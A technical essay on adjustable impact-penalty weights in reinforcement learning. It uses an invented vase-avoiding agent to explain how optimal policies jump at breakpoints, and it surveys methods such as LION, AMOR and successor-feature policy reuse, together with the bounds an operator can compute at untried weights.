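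That may not hold for an impact penalty, because the vase agent's detour isn't a blend of its two extreme behaviors. With Beta(0.1, 0.1), the weights at which the detour is best would come up in about 10 percent of episodes, versus 46 percent under uniform sampling. Swazinna and colleagues list interpolation between very different behaviors as a possible weakness, although they didn't encounter the problem in their experiments.

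LION was tested on the Industrial Benchmark, a simulator with the delays, noise and hidden variables common in real plants. The agent adjusts three controls to balance wear against consumption. The data were 16 logs of 100,000 steps each, recorded from good, mediocre and bad controllers with different shares of random actions mixed in. On 13 of the 16 logs, some setting of d matched or beat the best existing method, and on the other three it came close. This comparison favors LION somewhat, because it uses LION's best result across all settings of d, while each rival ran at one standard setting.

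The shape of the curves matters more to an operator. As d rose, the distance from the old controller grew steadily, while the return usually climbed to a single peak and then fell. It fell because a policy with too much freedom exploits errors in the networks' predictions. With one predictive network instead of four, the return fell earlier and more steeply on the logs from good and mediocre controllers.

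### Turning the dial step by step

Swazinna and colleagues suggest that the operator start at d = 0, raise d in steps of 0.05, and return to the previous setting at the first drop in return. This is like lowering λ from a high value, but without retraining. The researchers worked out where the rule would have stopped on three of the logs, without involving human operators, and compared LION with two alternatives. One was MOPO, an offline method that penalizes uncertain predictions, with a separate policy trained for each penalty weight. The other was RvS, a single policy that takes a target return as its input. Returns closer to zero are better.

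| Log | LION stops at | Equivalent λ | LION return | MOPO return | RvS return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad controller, 40% random actions | d = 1 | 0 | −102.4 | −107.2 | −158.2 |
| Mediocre controller, no random actions | d = 0.2 | 4 | −70.8 | −87.8 | −86.6 |
| Good controller, 60% random actions | d = 0.35 | 1.9 | −58.9 | −72.4 | −61.9 |

The search with MOPO began at a penalty weight of 2.5 and moved down in steps of 0.1, but it never got below 2.4. Separately trained policies often behaved very differently after a small change in weight, so an early drop in performance ended the search. LION's smoother curve may come from training all settings together, but MOPO also differs from LION in its penalty and its use of a value function, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

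Equal steps in d change λ by unequal amounts. The first four steps take λ from infinity to 19, 9, 5.7 and 4, while a step near the other end changes it by only a few hundredths. This spacing suits LION because its rewards and penalties are of similar size. An impact penalty in arbitrary units would first need the same rescaling to bring it to the size of the rewards.

The stopping rule would fail for an impact penalty because it relies on the task return falling when the agent has too much freedom, as it does in LION. The vase agent's return rises from 0 to 6 to 8 as λ falls, so an operator who waited for a drop would keep lowering λ until the agent broke the vase. The operator would have to monitor impact, or the damage itself.

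The two penalties also differ at their most cautious settings. LION at d = 0 works as well as the old controller did, and the operator knows what to expect from it. An agent with a very high impact penalty does nothing, so the operator has no familiar behavior to start from. But LION's penalty compares actions and ignores their effects, so if the old controller broke vases, LION's most cautious setting would break them too.

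LION trains without a critic. When Swazinna and colleagues added the same adjustable weight to TD3+BC, an offline method that uses a critic, the trained policy behaved the same at every setting. They suspect that training was unstable. Other weight-conditioned agents use critics successfully, so the failure isn't inevitable, but it shows that a network can take the weight as an input without its behavior depending on it. Testing the policy across a range of weights would reveal this.

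### Automatic dials and other kinds of caution

An operator who supervises many machines may not have time to adjust each one's trade-off by hand. *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL* (Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler, 2023) therefore adds an automatic search, AutoLION, and compares seven search strategies on 19 logs, including three from simulated swimming and walking robots. The strategy that stopped at the first drop in return almost never did worse than the old controller, but it ended with the lowest returns of the seven. A more relaxed strategy kept searching until the return fell below the old controller's, then went back to the best setting so far. It was nearly as safe by that measure and came close to the highest returns, but it did much worse when the number of trials was limited.

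All of these strategies search for higher return, so an autopilot of this kind would also set the vase agent's λ too low unless it had a separate measure of damage.

*Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kumar and Levine, 2022) also lets the agent adjust its own caution, but by changing a confidence level. The network takes a number δ and outputs a value that the true return should exceed with probability at least 1 − δ. A small δ gives pessimistic estimates, especially for actions that are rare in the training data. While the agent runs, it compares the predictions at different settings of δ with what happens and shifts toward the settings whose predictions fit.

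In a small grid world with lava, the agent was trained on data from a floor where it slipped 30 percent of the time, then tested on a floor half as slippery. Over ten episodes it became less pessimistic and took the shorter, riskier path. On 17 Atari games, adjusting δ during play raised the typical score from 64.7 to 77.8 on one dataset. On two others, the score rose from 56.2 to 59.1 and from 105.9 to 110.1, but both differences were within the margin of error.

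This agent is cautious only when it is uncertain what will happen. An agent that has seen a thousand vases break can predict the result of hitting another, so δ doesn't make it walk around the vase. An impact penalty has to discourage breaking the vase even when the agent's predictions are perfect.

In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) made a language model's caution adjustable after training. Their input, α, is the share of worst responses that counts in training. At α = 0.1, training aims to raise the average score of the model's worst tenth of responses. They found that feeding α into the model's parameters worked more reliably than writing it in the prompt. The method targets rare disasters, so changing α has no effect if the vase agent's short route breaks the vase every time, because the worst tenth of its runs is then the same as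 the average.

### AMOR: tuning a robot while it moves

*AMOR* (Alegre, Serifi and colleagues, 2025) uses a weight-conditioned policy to make robots and animated characters follow recorded human motions. Its reward has seven terms. Six measure how closely the character matches the recording in upper-body joints, lower-body joints, foot joints, hand and foot poses, body orientation, and body velocities. The seventh rewards smooth movement by penalizing high torques and abrupt changes in action, which makes it the closest of the seven to an impact penalty.

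Training uses the two-channel PPO loop, extended to seven channels, and draws a new set of weights for each episode, with every combination equally likely. Each term also includes a bonus for staying upright. Without it, a policy that mostly collects penalties learns to fall over quickly, because falling ends the episode and stops the penalties. An impact penalty would create the same problem if the agent could end an episode early.

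Training took about five days for each character. Afterwards, the researchers could change the weights on a two-legged robot and see the result immediately. With equal weights, the robot's joints shook much more during a dance than in simulation, and raising the smoothness weight reduced the shaking. A double pirouette required changing the weights during the movement, with more on velocity at the start to build up spin and more on smoothness at the end. Finding these weights took about a day, whereas each new attempt with a fixed-weight policy would have taken another five days of training. The researchers demonstrated the pirouette but did not report a success rate.

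The researchers also trained a higher-level policy to choose the weights from moment to moment. Its reward came from a network trained to distinguish the character's motion from the recordings. On a simulated humanoid, this reduced the average joint error from 10.02 to 9.55 degrees compared with equal weights. An engineer can read the chosen weights and see what the higher-level policy is favoring. If such a policy chose λ, however, its reward would determine how cautious the agent was, and a reward that ignored vases would favor a low λ.

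A policy trained only for equal weights learned faster and scored higher at those weights than the single network trained for all weights. Alegre and colleagues expect longer training to narrow the gap. They also sampled 8,192 sets of weights and found that no resulting outcome was worse than another on every term. This is a weak test with seven terms, because an outcome passes if it is even slightly better than each of the others on any one term.

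AMOR resembles an impact penalty less than LION does. Six of its reward terms describe the same task, the seventh concerns the robot's own body, and none represents damage to the surroundings.

### Robots that can drop something

*Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Namura, Hiromoto and colleagues at Fujitsu, 2026) describes a four-legged robot that carries loose, stacked boxes over slopes and steps. One group of rewards covers movement and the other covers the boxes, with a large one-time penalty for dropping each box. If w is the weight on the box rewards, the equivalent λ is w/(1 − w), once the program has put both groups on a common scale.

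In simulation, the researchers tested 21 values of w and found a continuous trade-off between speed and care from 0.4 to 1. Below 0.4, where λ is under about 0.67, the robot often dropped its boxes and scored badly on both groups. Its movement score fell partly because each test run ended when a box fell, whereas in training the robot had kept walking after a drop. If the test runs had continued too, the robot might have scored well on movement at these settings, as the vase agent does when it smashes the vase and carries on.

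A second network then learned to choose w from the robot's own motion, without sensors on the boxes. To avoid unstable switching, the network can update w only every 0.08 seconds, a quarter as often as the robot picks an action, and its training penalizes large changes. The penalty is weaker when the robot's commands or posture change quickly, so the network can still react. In one run over a slope, w was about 0.95 while the robot stood still, 0.5 to 0.7 on flat ground, 0.8 on the way up and 0.9 on the way down. These values correspond to λ from about 1 to 19.

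On the real robot, this system succeeded in 68 of 80 trials, compared with 54 for a policy with fixed reward weights. In simulation, its success rate averaged 0.699 over loads of zero to three boxes. Choosing the best fixed w for each terrain and load after the fact gave 0.738. The second network therefore mainly saves the operator from sweeping over values of w. The designers still have to choose a trade-off in advance, because they set the weights on speed and box stability in the network's own reward.

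In *PCHC*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid to stand up after a fall while balancing energy use against resistance to pushes. As the weight on resistance rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, the share of trials in which the robot stayed standing after a strong push rose from 62 to 68, 76, 92 and 97 percent. The largest gain came between 0.5 and 0.75. Energy use rose from 463 to 666 joules over the full range. In a simulated demonstration, the robot stayed stable when the researchers instantly switched the weights from one extreme to the other mid-task.

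Only these two objectives depend on the dial. The rewards for basic stability and for standing up always count in full. Even so, Li and colleagues warn that too large an energy penalty can keep the robot from standing up, much as a high λ keeps the vase agent from setting out. The same arrangement could work for an impact penalty, with the operator able to adjust the penalty but not the protection against the worst known harms.

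### Language models with preference weights

Several language models now take preference weights as an input. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Language Policy*, fine-tuned a single model whose balance between objectives can be adjusted during use, and tested it on two summarization datasets. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, put the weights for helpfulness and harmlessness in the text before each prompt. When a user asked how to get a bank job with a fake identity, their model advised against it and explained the risks at a helpfulness weight of 0.8, and declined to help at 0.2. Results depended on the weights sampled in training. When training favored extreme weights, as LION's does, the model could be helpful or harmless but couldn't balance the two. On a summarization task, when training favored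 middle weights, the model wrote much the same way at every setting. Gupta and colleagues conclude that weights "can guide the outcomes but not guarantee them". *One Model for All* (2026) also aims to cover many preferences in one training run, and defines controllability as systematic change in behavior in response to those preferences. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) questions the usual practice of maximizing the average score over sampled weights and uses an adversarial distribution of weights instead. Most of the scores in these papers rate the text of a reply, whereas an impact penalty would have to measure what happens after someone acts on it.

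### When a setting fails

In all of these systems, people could see when a setting failed and undo it. LION's operator sees the return drop and goes back to the previous setting. AMOR's engineers could hear the robot's motors shaking and raise the smoothness weight. Someone can restack fallen boxes, and a user can discard a bad reply. Much of the testing took place in simulators, where a failure does no damage.

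An operator who lowers λ may not notice the resulting side effects or be able to undo them. An impact penalty is meant to cover damage that nobody thought to list, so the operator may not be watching the thing that breaks. The task return won't show the damage and may even go up. If the agent breaks a vase, for example, and the operator notices and raises λ again, the vase stays broken. With a stepwise baseline, the agent would have no reason to repair it, because the vase would also stay broken if the agent did nothing.

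## Why the best policy changes in jumps as the weight changes

A small reduction in the penalty weight λ can make an agent break a vase it would otherwise have walked around, even if the agent follows the best possible policy at every weight. The agent chooses among a limited number of plans, and one plan remains the best until the weight has changed enough for another to score higher.

### Four plans and two breakpoints

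Suppose the vase agent has four plans. It can stay put, go round the vase and nudge a chair, squeeze past the vase and scrape the wall, or go straight through. The figures are again invented and replace the earlier ones.

| Plan | R | C | Score | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 | At λ = 3 | At λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Go round | 6 | 1 | 6 − λ | 5.5 | 5 | 3 | −2 |
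| Squeeze past | 7.5 | 3 | 7.5 − 3λ | 6 | 4.5 | −1.5 | −16.5 |
| Go through | 10 | 5 | 10 − 5λ | 7.5 | 5 | −5 | −30 |

Going through beats going round when 10 − 5λ > 6 − λ, or λ < 1. Going round beats staying put when λ < 6. So the best plan is to go through when λ is below 1, go round when λ is between 1 and 6, and stay put when λ is above 6.

Squeezing past is never the best plan, because it beats going through only when λ is above 1.25 and beats going round only when λ is below 0.75. It is still on the Pareto front among these four plans, because any plan that improves on its return or its impact is worse on the other.

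Breakpoints also occur with real impact measures, as at λ = 1 in the grid worlds of Turner and colleagues.

### The best score has a kink where behavior jumps

Let V(λ) be the highest score that any policy π can reach at weight λ:

$$V(\lambda) = \max_{\pi} \left[ R_\pi - \lambda C_\pi \right]$$

Each plan's score is a straight line in λ that starts at R when λ is 0 and falls by C for each unit increase in λ. V(λ) is the height of the highest line at each λ, so it consists of straight pieces that meet at the breakpoints. The slope of each piece is minus the impact of the plan that is best there.

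Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues (2014), in *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, explain why this holds for any decision problem with finitely many states and actions. Once λ is fixed, r − λc is an ordinary reward, so some deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in the same state, does as well as any policy that acts at random or remembers the past. There are finitely many deterministic policies, so V(λ) is the highest of finitely many lines.

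V(λ) is also convex, meaning it never rises above the straight line between two of its points. At the weight halfway between λ₁ and λ₂, any policy's score is the average of its scores at λ₁ and λ₂, which are at most V(λ₁) and V(λ₂). The best score at the halfway point is therefore at most the average of V(λ₁) and V(λ₂). The same argument works at any other weight between λ₁ and λ₂, so the best scores at two tested weights set an upper limit on the best score at every weight in between.

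A sweep close to the breakpoints would give these results for an agent that always picks the best plan:

| λ | Plan | Task return | Impact | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | Go through | 10 | 5 | 5.05 |
| 1.01 | Go round | 6 | 1 | 4.99 |
| 5.99 | Go round | 6 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 6.01 | Stay put | 0 | 0 | 0 |

As λ rises from 0.99 to 1.01, the score falls by only 0.06, while the return and the impact each fall by 4. At λ = 1 the lost return and the avoided penalty cancel exactly, so the score is 5 on both sides of the jump. A plot of the score shows only a kink there, where the slope changes from −5 to −1. An operator who plotted only the score, which is what training maximizes, could easily miss the weight at which the agent starts breaking vases. Plots of the return and the impact would each show a sudden drop.

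### Why impact never rises with the weight

The jumps at least go in a predictable direction. Suppose λ₁ is smaller than λ₂. Let (R₁, C₁) be the outcome of a policy that is best at λ₁, and (R₂, C₂) the outcome of a policy that is best at λ₂. Each policy scores at least as well as the other at its own weight:

$$R_1 - \lambda_1 C_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1 C_2, \qquad R_2 - \lambda_2 C_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2 C_1$$

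Adding the two inequalities cancels the returns and leaves

$$(\lambda_2 - \lambda_1)(C_1 - C_2) \ge 0$$

Since λ₂ − λ₁ is positive, C₁ is at least as large as C₂, so the best policy at the higher weight never has more impact. The first inequality then shows that its return is never higher either. If the two impacts differ, the inequalities also give

$$\lambda_1 \le \frac{R_1 - R_2}{C_1 - C_2} \le \lambda_2$$

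The fraction is the return the agent gives up for each unit of impact it avoids. Between going through and going round, it is 4/4 = 1, so those two plans tie at a weight of 1.

So when an operator lowers λ, the impact of the best policy stays the same or goes up. The proof doesn't limit how much the impact can rise in one step, so it doesn't rule out the "precipitous jump" that worried Armstrong and Levinstein.

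The proof works for any set of plans, finite or not, but it requires the penalty for each action to be the same at every weight and both policies to be the best at their weights. A trained network only comes close to the best policy, so its impact can rise with λ.

The result also applies only to impact as the penalty measures it. In Lindner and colleagues' chemical plant example, raising λ from zero could make the agent switch to a reaction that releases less waste but more poison. The harm would grow even though measured impact would fall, as the proof shows it must.

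### Plans that no weight selects

Plotting each plan with its impact on the horizontal axis and its return on the vertical axis shows why no weight selects squeezing past. Outcomes with equal scores lie on a straight line with slope λ, and the best plan is the first point that this line touches as it moves down from above. Raising λ makes the line steeper. At λ = 1, the line touches going through and going round at the same time. Squeezing past has an impact of 3 and a return of 7.5, which is below the line's return of 8 at that impact.

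If squeezing past earned slightly more, at 8.5, it would be the best plan for weights between 0.75 and 1.25. Impact would then fall from 5 to 3 at a weight of 0.75 and from 3 to 1 at 1.25, instead of falling from 5 to 1 in a single jump.

Roijers and colleagues give the example of a mining company with three possible sites. Two sites each contain one mineral, and the third contains both but in smaller amounts. The owner may prefer the third site because it partly satisfies every client, but there may be no pair of mineral prices at which that site brings in the most money.

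Hugh Everett described this limitation in 1963, in *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*. Any solution found by weighting is a true solution, but weighting may not find one for every problem. If going round has the highest score at some λ, no plan with an impact of 1 or less can earn more, because that plan would have scored higher. But squeezing past is the best of the four plans if impact can be at most 3, and the operator would need another tool, such as an impact budget, to find it.

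Squeezing past is also no longer on the Pareto front if the agent may choose at random. An agent that flips a fair coin between going round and going through has an expected return of 8 and an expected impact of 3, which beats squeezing past. More generally, Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves that in a finite problem where the agent may randomize, every policy on the Pareto front is a best policy at some positive setting of the weights.

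This doesn't help an operator much. The coin-flipping agent ties for best only at λ = 1, where every mixture of the two plans is equally good, so setting λ to 1 doesn't determine how often the agent goes through the vase. And although the coin flip has the same expected impact as squeezing past, it breaks the vase in half of all runs, while squeezing past scrapes the wall every time. An operator may care a great deal about that difference.

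### Continuous values, discontinuous actions

Changing λ changes an agent's reward, and other small changes to the reward can have the same effect. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the best policy depends on the reward. It focuses mainly on language models, but its theorems cover decision problems in general.

Xu begins with a standard result about the optimal value of an action, which assumes that the agent behaves as well as possible afterwards. If the reward for every step changes by at most δ, no optimal value changes by more than

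$$\frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

where γ is the discount factor. The bound adds up the largest possible change at every future step, δ + γδ + γ²δ and so on. Small changes in the reward therefore produce small changes in the optimal values.

The best action can still change abruptly, because it depends on which action has the highest value. At λ = 0.99, going through is worth 5.05 and going round 5.01. At λ = 1.01, they are worth 4.95 and 4.99. Neither value has changed by more than 0.1, but going round is now the best action.

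Xu proves that the best policy varies continuously with the reward as long as each state has a single best action under that reward and all nearby ones. If the agent has finitely many actions, it can't change its action gradually, so a small enough change in the reward leaves its choice in any given state unchanged. This is why going round stays the best plan for weights from 1 to 6.

Where two actions tie for best, some arbitrarily small change in the reward makes the policy jump. The proof constructs such a change by adding a small amount ε to the value of one tied action, then working backward to find the reward that would produce the new values. That reward differs from the original by at most (1 + γ)ε and makes the action strictly better than all the others. The policy jumps even if it chooses at random among tied actions. With two tied actions, the probability of choosing the improved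 one rises from one half to one.

By the theorem, some small change in the reward breaks a tie, but changing λ may not break it. If the agent can go round the vase on the left or on the right, with the same return and impact either way, the two routes tie at every λ. Changing λ breaks a tie only between plans that differ in impact, so every jump that λ forces shows up in a record of C. A trained agent might still switch between the two routes from one weight to the next, but only because of accidents in training.

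A tiny change in the reward doesn't make a clearly worse action the best one. The risk comes from plans that score nearly the same at the operator's chosen weight but have very different impacts.

Xu also reports an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images. Separate reward models scored its answers to safety prompts, human-values prompts and general prompts. A slight change to the safety reward model alone led to large changes in results on a range of safety and values benchmarks. But the experiment compares one trained model with another, and training runs differ even without such a change, so it is much weaker evidence for jumps than the proof is.

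The best policy can change abruptly even though the values change continuously with the weight. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a paper on learning rewards from a teacher's comparisons, uses the continuity of the values to justify assuming that the best policy at any weight remains the best within some fixed distance of that weight. The vase agent is a counterexample, since its best plan changes between 0.999 and 1.001. Taken literally, the assumption would make the same policy best at every weight, because an operator could get from any weight to any other in steps of that fixed distance without the best policy changing, and there would be no reason to make the weight adjustable.

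### Each state can have its own breakpoint

The four plans are whole routes, but a policy chooses an action in every state, and the breakpoints can differ between states. Suppose the vase agent receives its whole reward when it arrives, and has already nudged the chair on its way round. Finishing will earn 6 with no further impact, so it is the best choice at any λ. At λ = 7, the agent should therefore carry on once it has passed the chair, even though it should stay put if it is still at the start. Raising λ in the middle of a run may therefore not stop the agent.

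*How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2024) shows that neighboring deterministic policies on the Pareto front of a finite, discounted problem almost always differ in just one state. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) proves a similar result for agents judged by their average cost over time. As λ changes, the best policy therefore usually changes in one state at a time.

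Changing the policy's action in a single state can have large effects. A policy that goes through and one that goes round may differ only in the step the agent takes where the routes divide, and that step determines whether the vase breaks.

Li and colleagues use this structure to search for the whole front. They start from one best policy, examine the policies that differ from it in a single state, and move along the front. In a problem with 1,000 states and five actions, each policy has 4,000 such neighbors, out of 5 to the power of 1,000 policies in total.

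With only return and impact to balance, finding the next breakpoint takes simple arithmetic. For each neighbor with less impact, divide the return lost by the impact avoided, and choose the neighbor with the smallest result. Starting from going through, the results are:

- going round: 4/4 = 1
- squeezing past: 2.5/2 = 1.25
- staying put: 10/5 = 2

The first breakpoint is therefore at λ = 1, where the agent switches to going round. Switching from going round to staying put gives up 6 units of return to avoid 1 unit of impact, so the second breakpoint is at λ = 6. This method finds every breakpoint without a sweep, but it needs a complete model of the environment, which designers have for a grid world but not for a real house.

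The result almost always holds because exact coincidences are rare when rewards and transitions are arbitrary numbers, but they are common in environments that people design. If a house has ten identical rooms with a vase in each, the best policy changes in all ten rooms at λ = 1, and total impact falls from 50 to 10. If the rooms differ, so that their breakpoints are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5, total impact falls in ten smaller steps. A sweep that recorded only the total might then appear to show a gentle slope, even though the agent's behavior changes abruptly in every room.

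### When the jumps are small

Jumps are small when the agent has many plans with closely spaced trade-offs, as in much continuous control, where an agent sets quantities such as speed or force. Suppose a robot crosses a dusty floor at speed v, with a return of 8v and an impact of v² from the dust it stirs up. Its score is

$$8v - \lambda v^2$$

which is highest at v = 4/λ. When λ rises from 2 to 2.1, the best speed falls from 2 to about 1.9 and impact falls from 4 to about 3.6, with no jump at any point. If the robot could use only whole-number speeds, it would slow from 3 to 2 at λ = 1.6, and impact would drop from 9 to 4. With speeds in steps of a tenth, each breakpoint near λ = 2 would change impact by only about 0.4.

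Even when the jumps are small, the best policy can stay the same over wide ranges of λ. In an example from Luo and Pappas, a sensor tracks a moving mechanical system and sends its estimates over an unreliable link. Here λ is the cost of each transmission, so transmissions correspond to impact. The best policy is to wait a certain number of steps after the last successful update and then transmit. At each breakpoint the waiting time changes by one step. In one setting, the same waiting time is best for every λ between 108.7 and 178.1, so an operator could raise the weight by more than 60 percent without changing the best policy.

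The best policy can change in large jumps even when actions are continuous. The dusty floor has no jumps because each extra unit of impact gains the robot less return than the one before. For the vase agent, the gains increase. Moving from going round to squeezing past gains 0.75 units of return for each extra unit of impact, and moving from squeezing past to going through gains 1.25. Any penalty weight low enough to make the first step worthwhile also makes the second worthwhile, so the best agent never stops at squeezing past.

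All-or-nothing damage often creates this pattern. A robot may be able to pass a vase at any distance, but once it is close enough to knock the vase over, moving even closer saves time without adding damage. The damage is also all-or-nothing when a robot drops a box, as in the work of Namura and colleagues. Impact penalties are meant to prevent many accidents of this kind, so smooth trade-offs between speed and energy in robots are weak evidence that an agent with an impact penalty would respond smoothly to λ.

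## What can be guaranteed at an untried weight

An operator who has observed an agent's score and impact at two penalty weights can calculate limits on both at the weights in between, without running the agent there. If the agent follows the best policy at every weight, those two observations are enough. For a trained network, the limits also depend on how far it falls short of the best score, which an operator usually can't measure.

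### Between two observations of a perfect agent

Suppose the vase agent always picks the best of its four plans, and the operator has run it at λ = 0.5 and λ = 3. At 0.5 it goes through the vase, with a return of 10, an impact of 5 and a score of 7.5. At 3 it goes around the vase, with a return of 6, an impact of 1 and a score of 3. The operator now wants to use λ = 1. It doesn't matter whether training sampled this weight, because the agent picks the best plan at every weight.

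Convexity gives an upper limit on the score. The new weight lies a fifth of the way from 0.5 to 3, so the best score there is at most

0.8 × 7.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 6.6.

The two observed plans give the lower limit. Each scores 5 at λ = 1, so a perfect agent scores at least 5 there. The true best score is 5, but two observations can't establish this. An undiscovered plan with a return of 8.4 and an impact of 1.8 would only tie with the observed plans at λ = 0.5 and λ = 3, but it would score 6.6 at λ = 1.

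Since the best policy's impact never rises as the weight increases, its impact at λ = 1 lies between 1 and 5. The operator knows the score to within 1.6 but can't tell whether the agent will nudge a chair or break the vase.

If the agent has the same impact at both tested weights, the upper and lower limits are equal at every weight in between. For example, an agent that goes round at λ = 2 and at λ = 5 has an impact of exactly 1 and a return of exactly 6 at all the weights between them, so the operator doesn't need to test those weights.

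Outside the tested range, the limits on impact depend on whether the new weight is higher or lower. At λ = 8, impact can't exceed the 1 observed at λ = 3. At λ = 0.2, impact is at least 5, and the observations set no upper limit. For example, a plan with a return of 57 and an impact of 100 would not be chosen at either tested weight but would easily be chosen at 0.2. An operator who starts at a high λ and works downward therefore has no upper limit on impact at each new weight.

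### When the policies fall short

A trained policy rarely earns the best possible score. Let e₁ be the shortfall at λ₁, meaning the best score at that weight minus the score the policy earns, and let e₂ be the shortfall at a larger weight λ₂. Each policy may now lose to the other at its own weight, but by no more than its shortfall:

$$R_1 - \lambda_1 C_1 \ge R_2 - \lambda_1 C_2 - e_1, \qquad R_2 - \lambda_2 C_2 \ge R_1 - \lambda_2 C_1 - e_2$$

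Adding the inequalities and rearranging gives

$$C_2 - C_1 \le \frac{e_1 + e_2}{\lambda_2 - \lambda_1}$$

With no shortfall, the right side is zero, so impact can't rise when the operator raises the penalty weight. With a combined shortfall of 0.2 and weights 0.1 apart, impact can rise by up to 0.2/0.1 = 2.

Halving the step to 0.05 doubles the possible rise to 4, and the vase agent can reach that limit. Suppose it goes round at λ = 0.975 and through at λ = 1.025, although the other route would score 0.1 more in each case. It then breaks the vase only at the higher weight, where it should be more cautious, even though its score is within about 2 percent of the best at both weights.

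Small steps weaken this guarantee because nearby weights rank plans almost identically. Moving λ by 0.05 changes the score gap between going round and going through by only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so small errors can reverse the order. Small steps are no more dangerous as a result, and they still let an operator stop early. But the formula is more useful for weights that are far apart. Between 0.5 and 3, the same combined shortfall of 0.2 allows a rise of only 0.08.

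An operator can also use the formula to detect errors. If a sweep finds an impact of 1 at λ = 2 and 3 at λ = 2.5, the shortfalls at those two weights must add up to at least 0.5 × 2 = 1. A sweep without such a rise doesn't show that the network is good, because a policy that stands still at every weight would also pass, despite falling short by 7.5 at λ = 0.5.

### Reusing policies from other weights

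At an untried weight, a network may do worse than it would have if the operator had left its input at a tested value. For example, if the network goes round when its input is 3, the operator can keep the input at 3 and count on a score of 5 at λ = 1. Generalized policy improvement builds on this idea by combining several policies that the agent already has.

The method uses successor features. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) defines these as the expected discounted totals of each part of the reward when the agent takes a given action and then follows a fixed policy. For an impact penalty, the parts are task reward and impact, so the successor features of stored policy i are the pair Q_R^i(s,a) and Q_C^i(s,a), the same kind of prediction that a two-channel critic makes. Because the policy is fixed, neither number depends on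 λ, so the agent can use the same pair to score the policy at any weight.

At a new weight, the agent considers every action followed by every stored policy, and takes the action with the highest score:

$$a = \arg\max_{a'} \max_i \left[ Q_R^i(s,a') - \lambda\, Q_C^i(s,a') \right]$$

The combined policy compares the stored policies' forecast scores at every step, so it can switch between them during a run. Barreto and colleagues proved that, with exact forecasts, it scores at least as well as the best stored policy from any state. If the forecast scores can be wrong by up to ε, it can score at most 2ε/(1 − γ) below the best stored policy, where γ is the discount factor.

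The combined policy can also beat every stored one. Suppose the vase agent has stored only two policies, going through and staying put, which both score 0 at λ = 2. Suppose also that the going-through policy would follow the detour to the end if it started one step along it. Taking that first step and then following the going-through policy scores 6 − 2 = 4, so the agent goes round the vase without having trained at λ = 2.

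### How much score a new weight can cost

Barreto and colleagues also limit how far the combined policy can fall below the best possible score at a new weight. In the notation of the penalized score, their result is

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left( \phi_{\max}\, \min_j |\lambda - \lambda_j| + \varepsilon \right)$$

λ is the new weight, and the λ_j are the weights for which the agent has stored policies. The minimum is the distance from λ to the nearest λ_j. φ_max is the largest value of √(r² + c²) in any step. ε is the largest error in the forecast scores at the new weight. ε doesn't cover errors in the stored policies, which must be exactly optimal at their own weights.

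The task reward r is the same at every weight, so the largest single-step impact can replace φ_max in the proof. Suppose that impact is 5, γ is 0.99, the forecasts are exact and the nearest stored weight is 0.5 away. The loss bound is then 2 × 100 × 5 × 0.5 = 500, although no plan in the example scores more than 10. To guarantee a loss of at most 1, the agent would need stored policies at weights 0.002 apart, or about 3,000 policies for weights from 0 to 6, although three are enough in practice.

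The limit is so loose because it allows for the agent breaking a vase at every step, forever. If the operator knows that total impact can't exceed 5, a simpler argument gives a much lower limit. A stored policy is the best at its own weight, and moving the weight by 0.5 changes the score gap between two plans by 0.5 times the difference in their impacts. The reused policy therefore scores at most 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 below the best policy at the new weight.

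In *Policy Caches with Successor Features*, Nemecek and Parr (2021) calculate an upper limit from the observed scores of stored policies. For return and impact, this is the same limit that gave 6.6. They also show that the limit of Barreto and colleagues is close to the best that can be calculated from the reward functions alone. In their grid-world tests, Barreto's limit was far looser than the one based on scores.

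Nemecek and Parr use the gap between the upper and lower limits to decide whether to train another policy. For the vase agent at λ = 1, the gap is 1.6, or 32 percent of the guaranteed score, so an operator with a tolerance of 10 percent would train another policy. In a grid world where the agent collected objects whose values changed from task to task, it could skip training for about two-thirds of new tasks at the same tolerance. The upper limit applies only between trained weights, so it wouldn't help an operator who lowers λ below all of them.

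### Covering every weight with a few policies

Storing policies at evenly spaced weights wastes effort when only a few plans are ever best. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022) proved in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* that generalized policy improvement is optimal at every weight if the stored set contains a best policy for each weight. For the vase agent, that set consists of going through, going round and staying put.

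Their algorithm finds the set by training next where the stored policies could be furthest from the best score. That point is always a weight where the best stored plans tie, or an end of the range. For the vase agent, the search goes like this:

1. Training for task reward alone finds going through, and training for low impact alone finds staying put.
2. These two plans tie at λ = 2. Training there finds going round, which scores 4 instead of 0.
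3. Going round ties with going through at λ = 1 and with staying put at λ = 6. Training at both weights finds nothing better, so the search ends.

Five rounds of training have been enough to determine which policy to use at every weight, including weights that training never sampled. If each round finds a policy whose score is within some fixed distance of the best, the finished set contains a policy within that distance at every weight. In a treasure-hunting game, Alegre and colleagues recovered every outcome in the full set by combining only three policies.

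An operator can use the same rule to choose which weights to test on a perfect agent. The plans observed in the runs at 0.5 and 3 tie at λ = 1, where each scores 5. A third run there would also score 5, so no undiscovered plan could beat both observed plans anywhere between 0.5 and 3. This conclusion is less secure for a trained network, which may have failed to learn a better plan.

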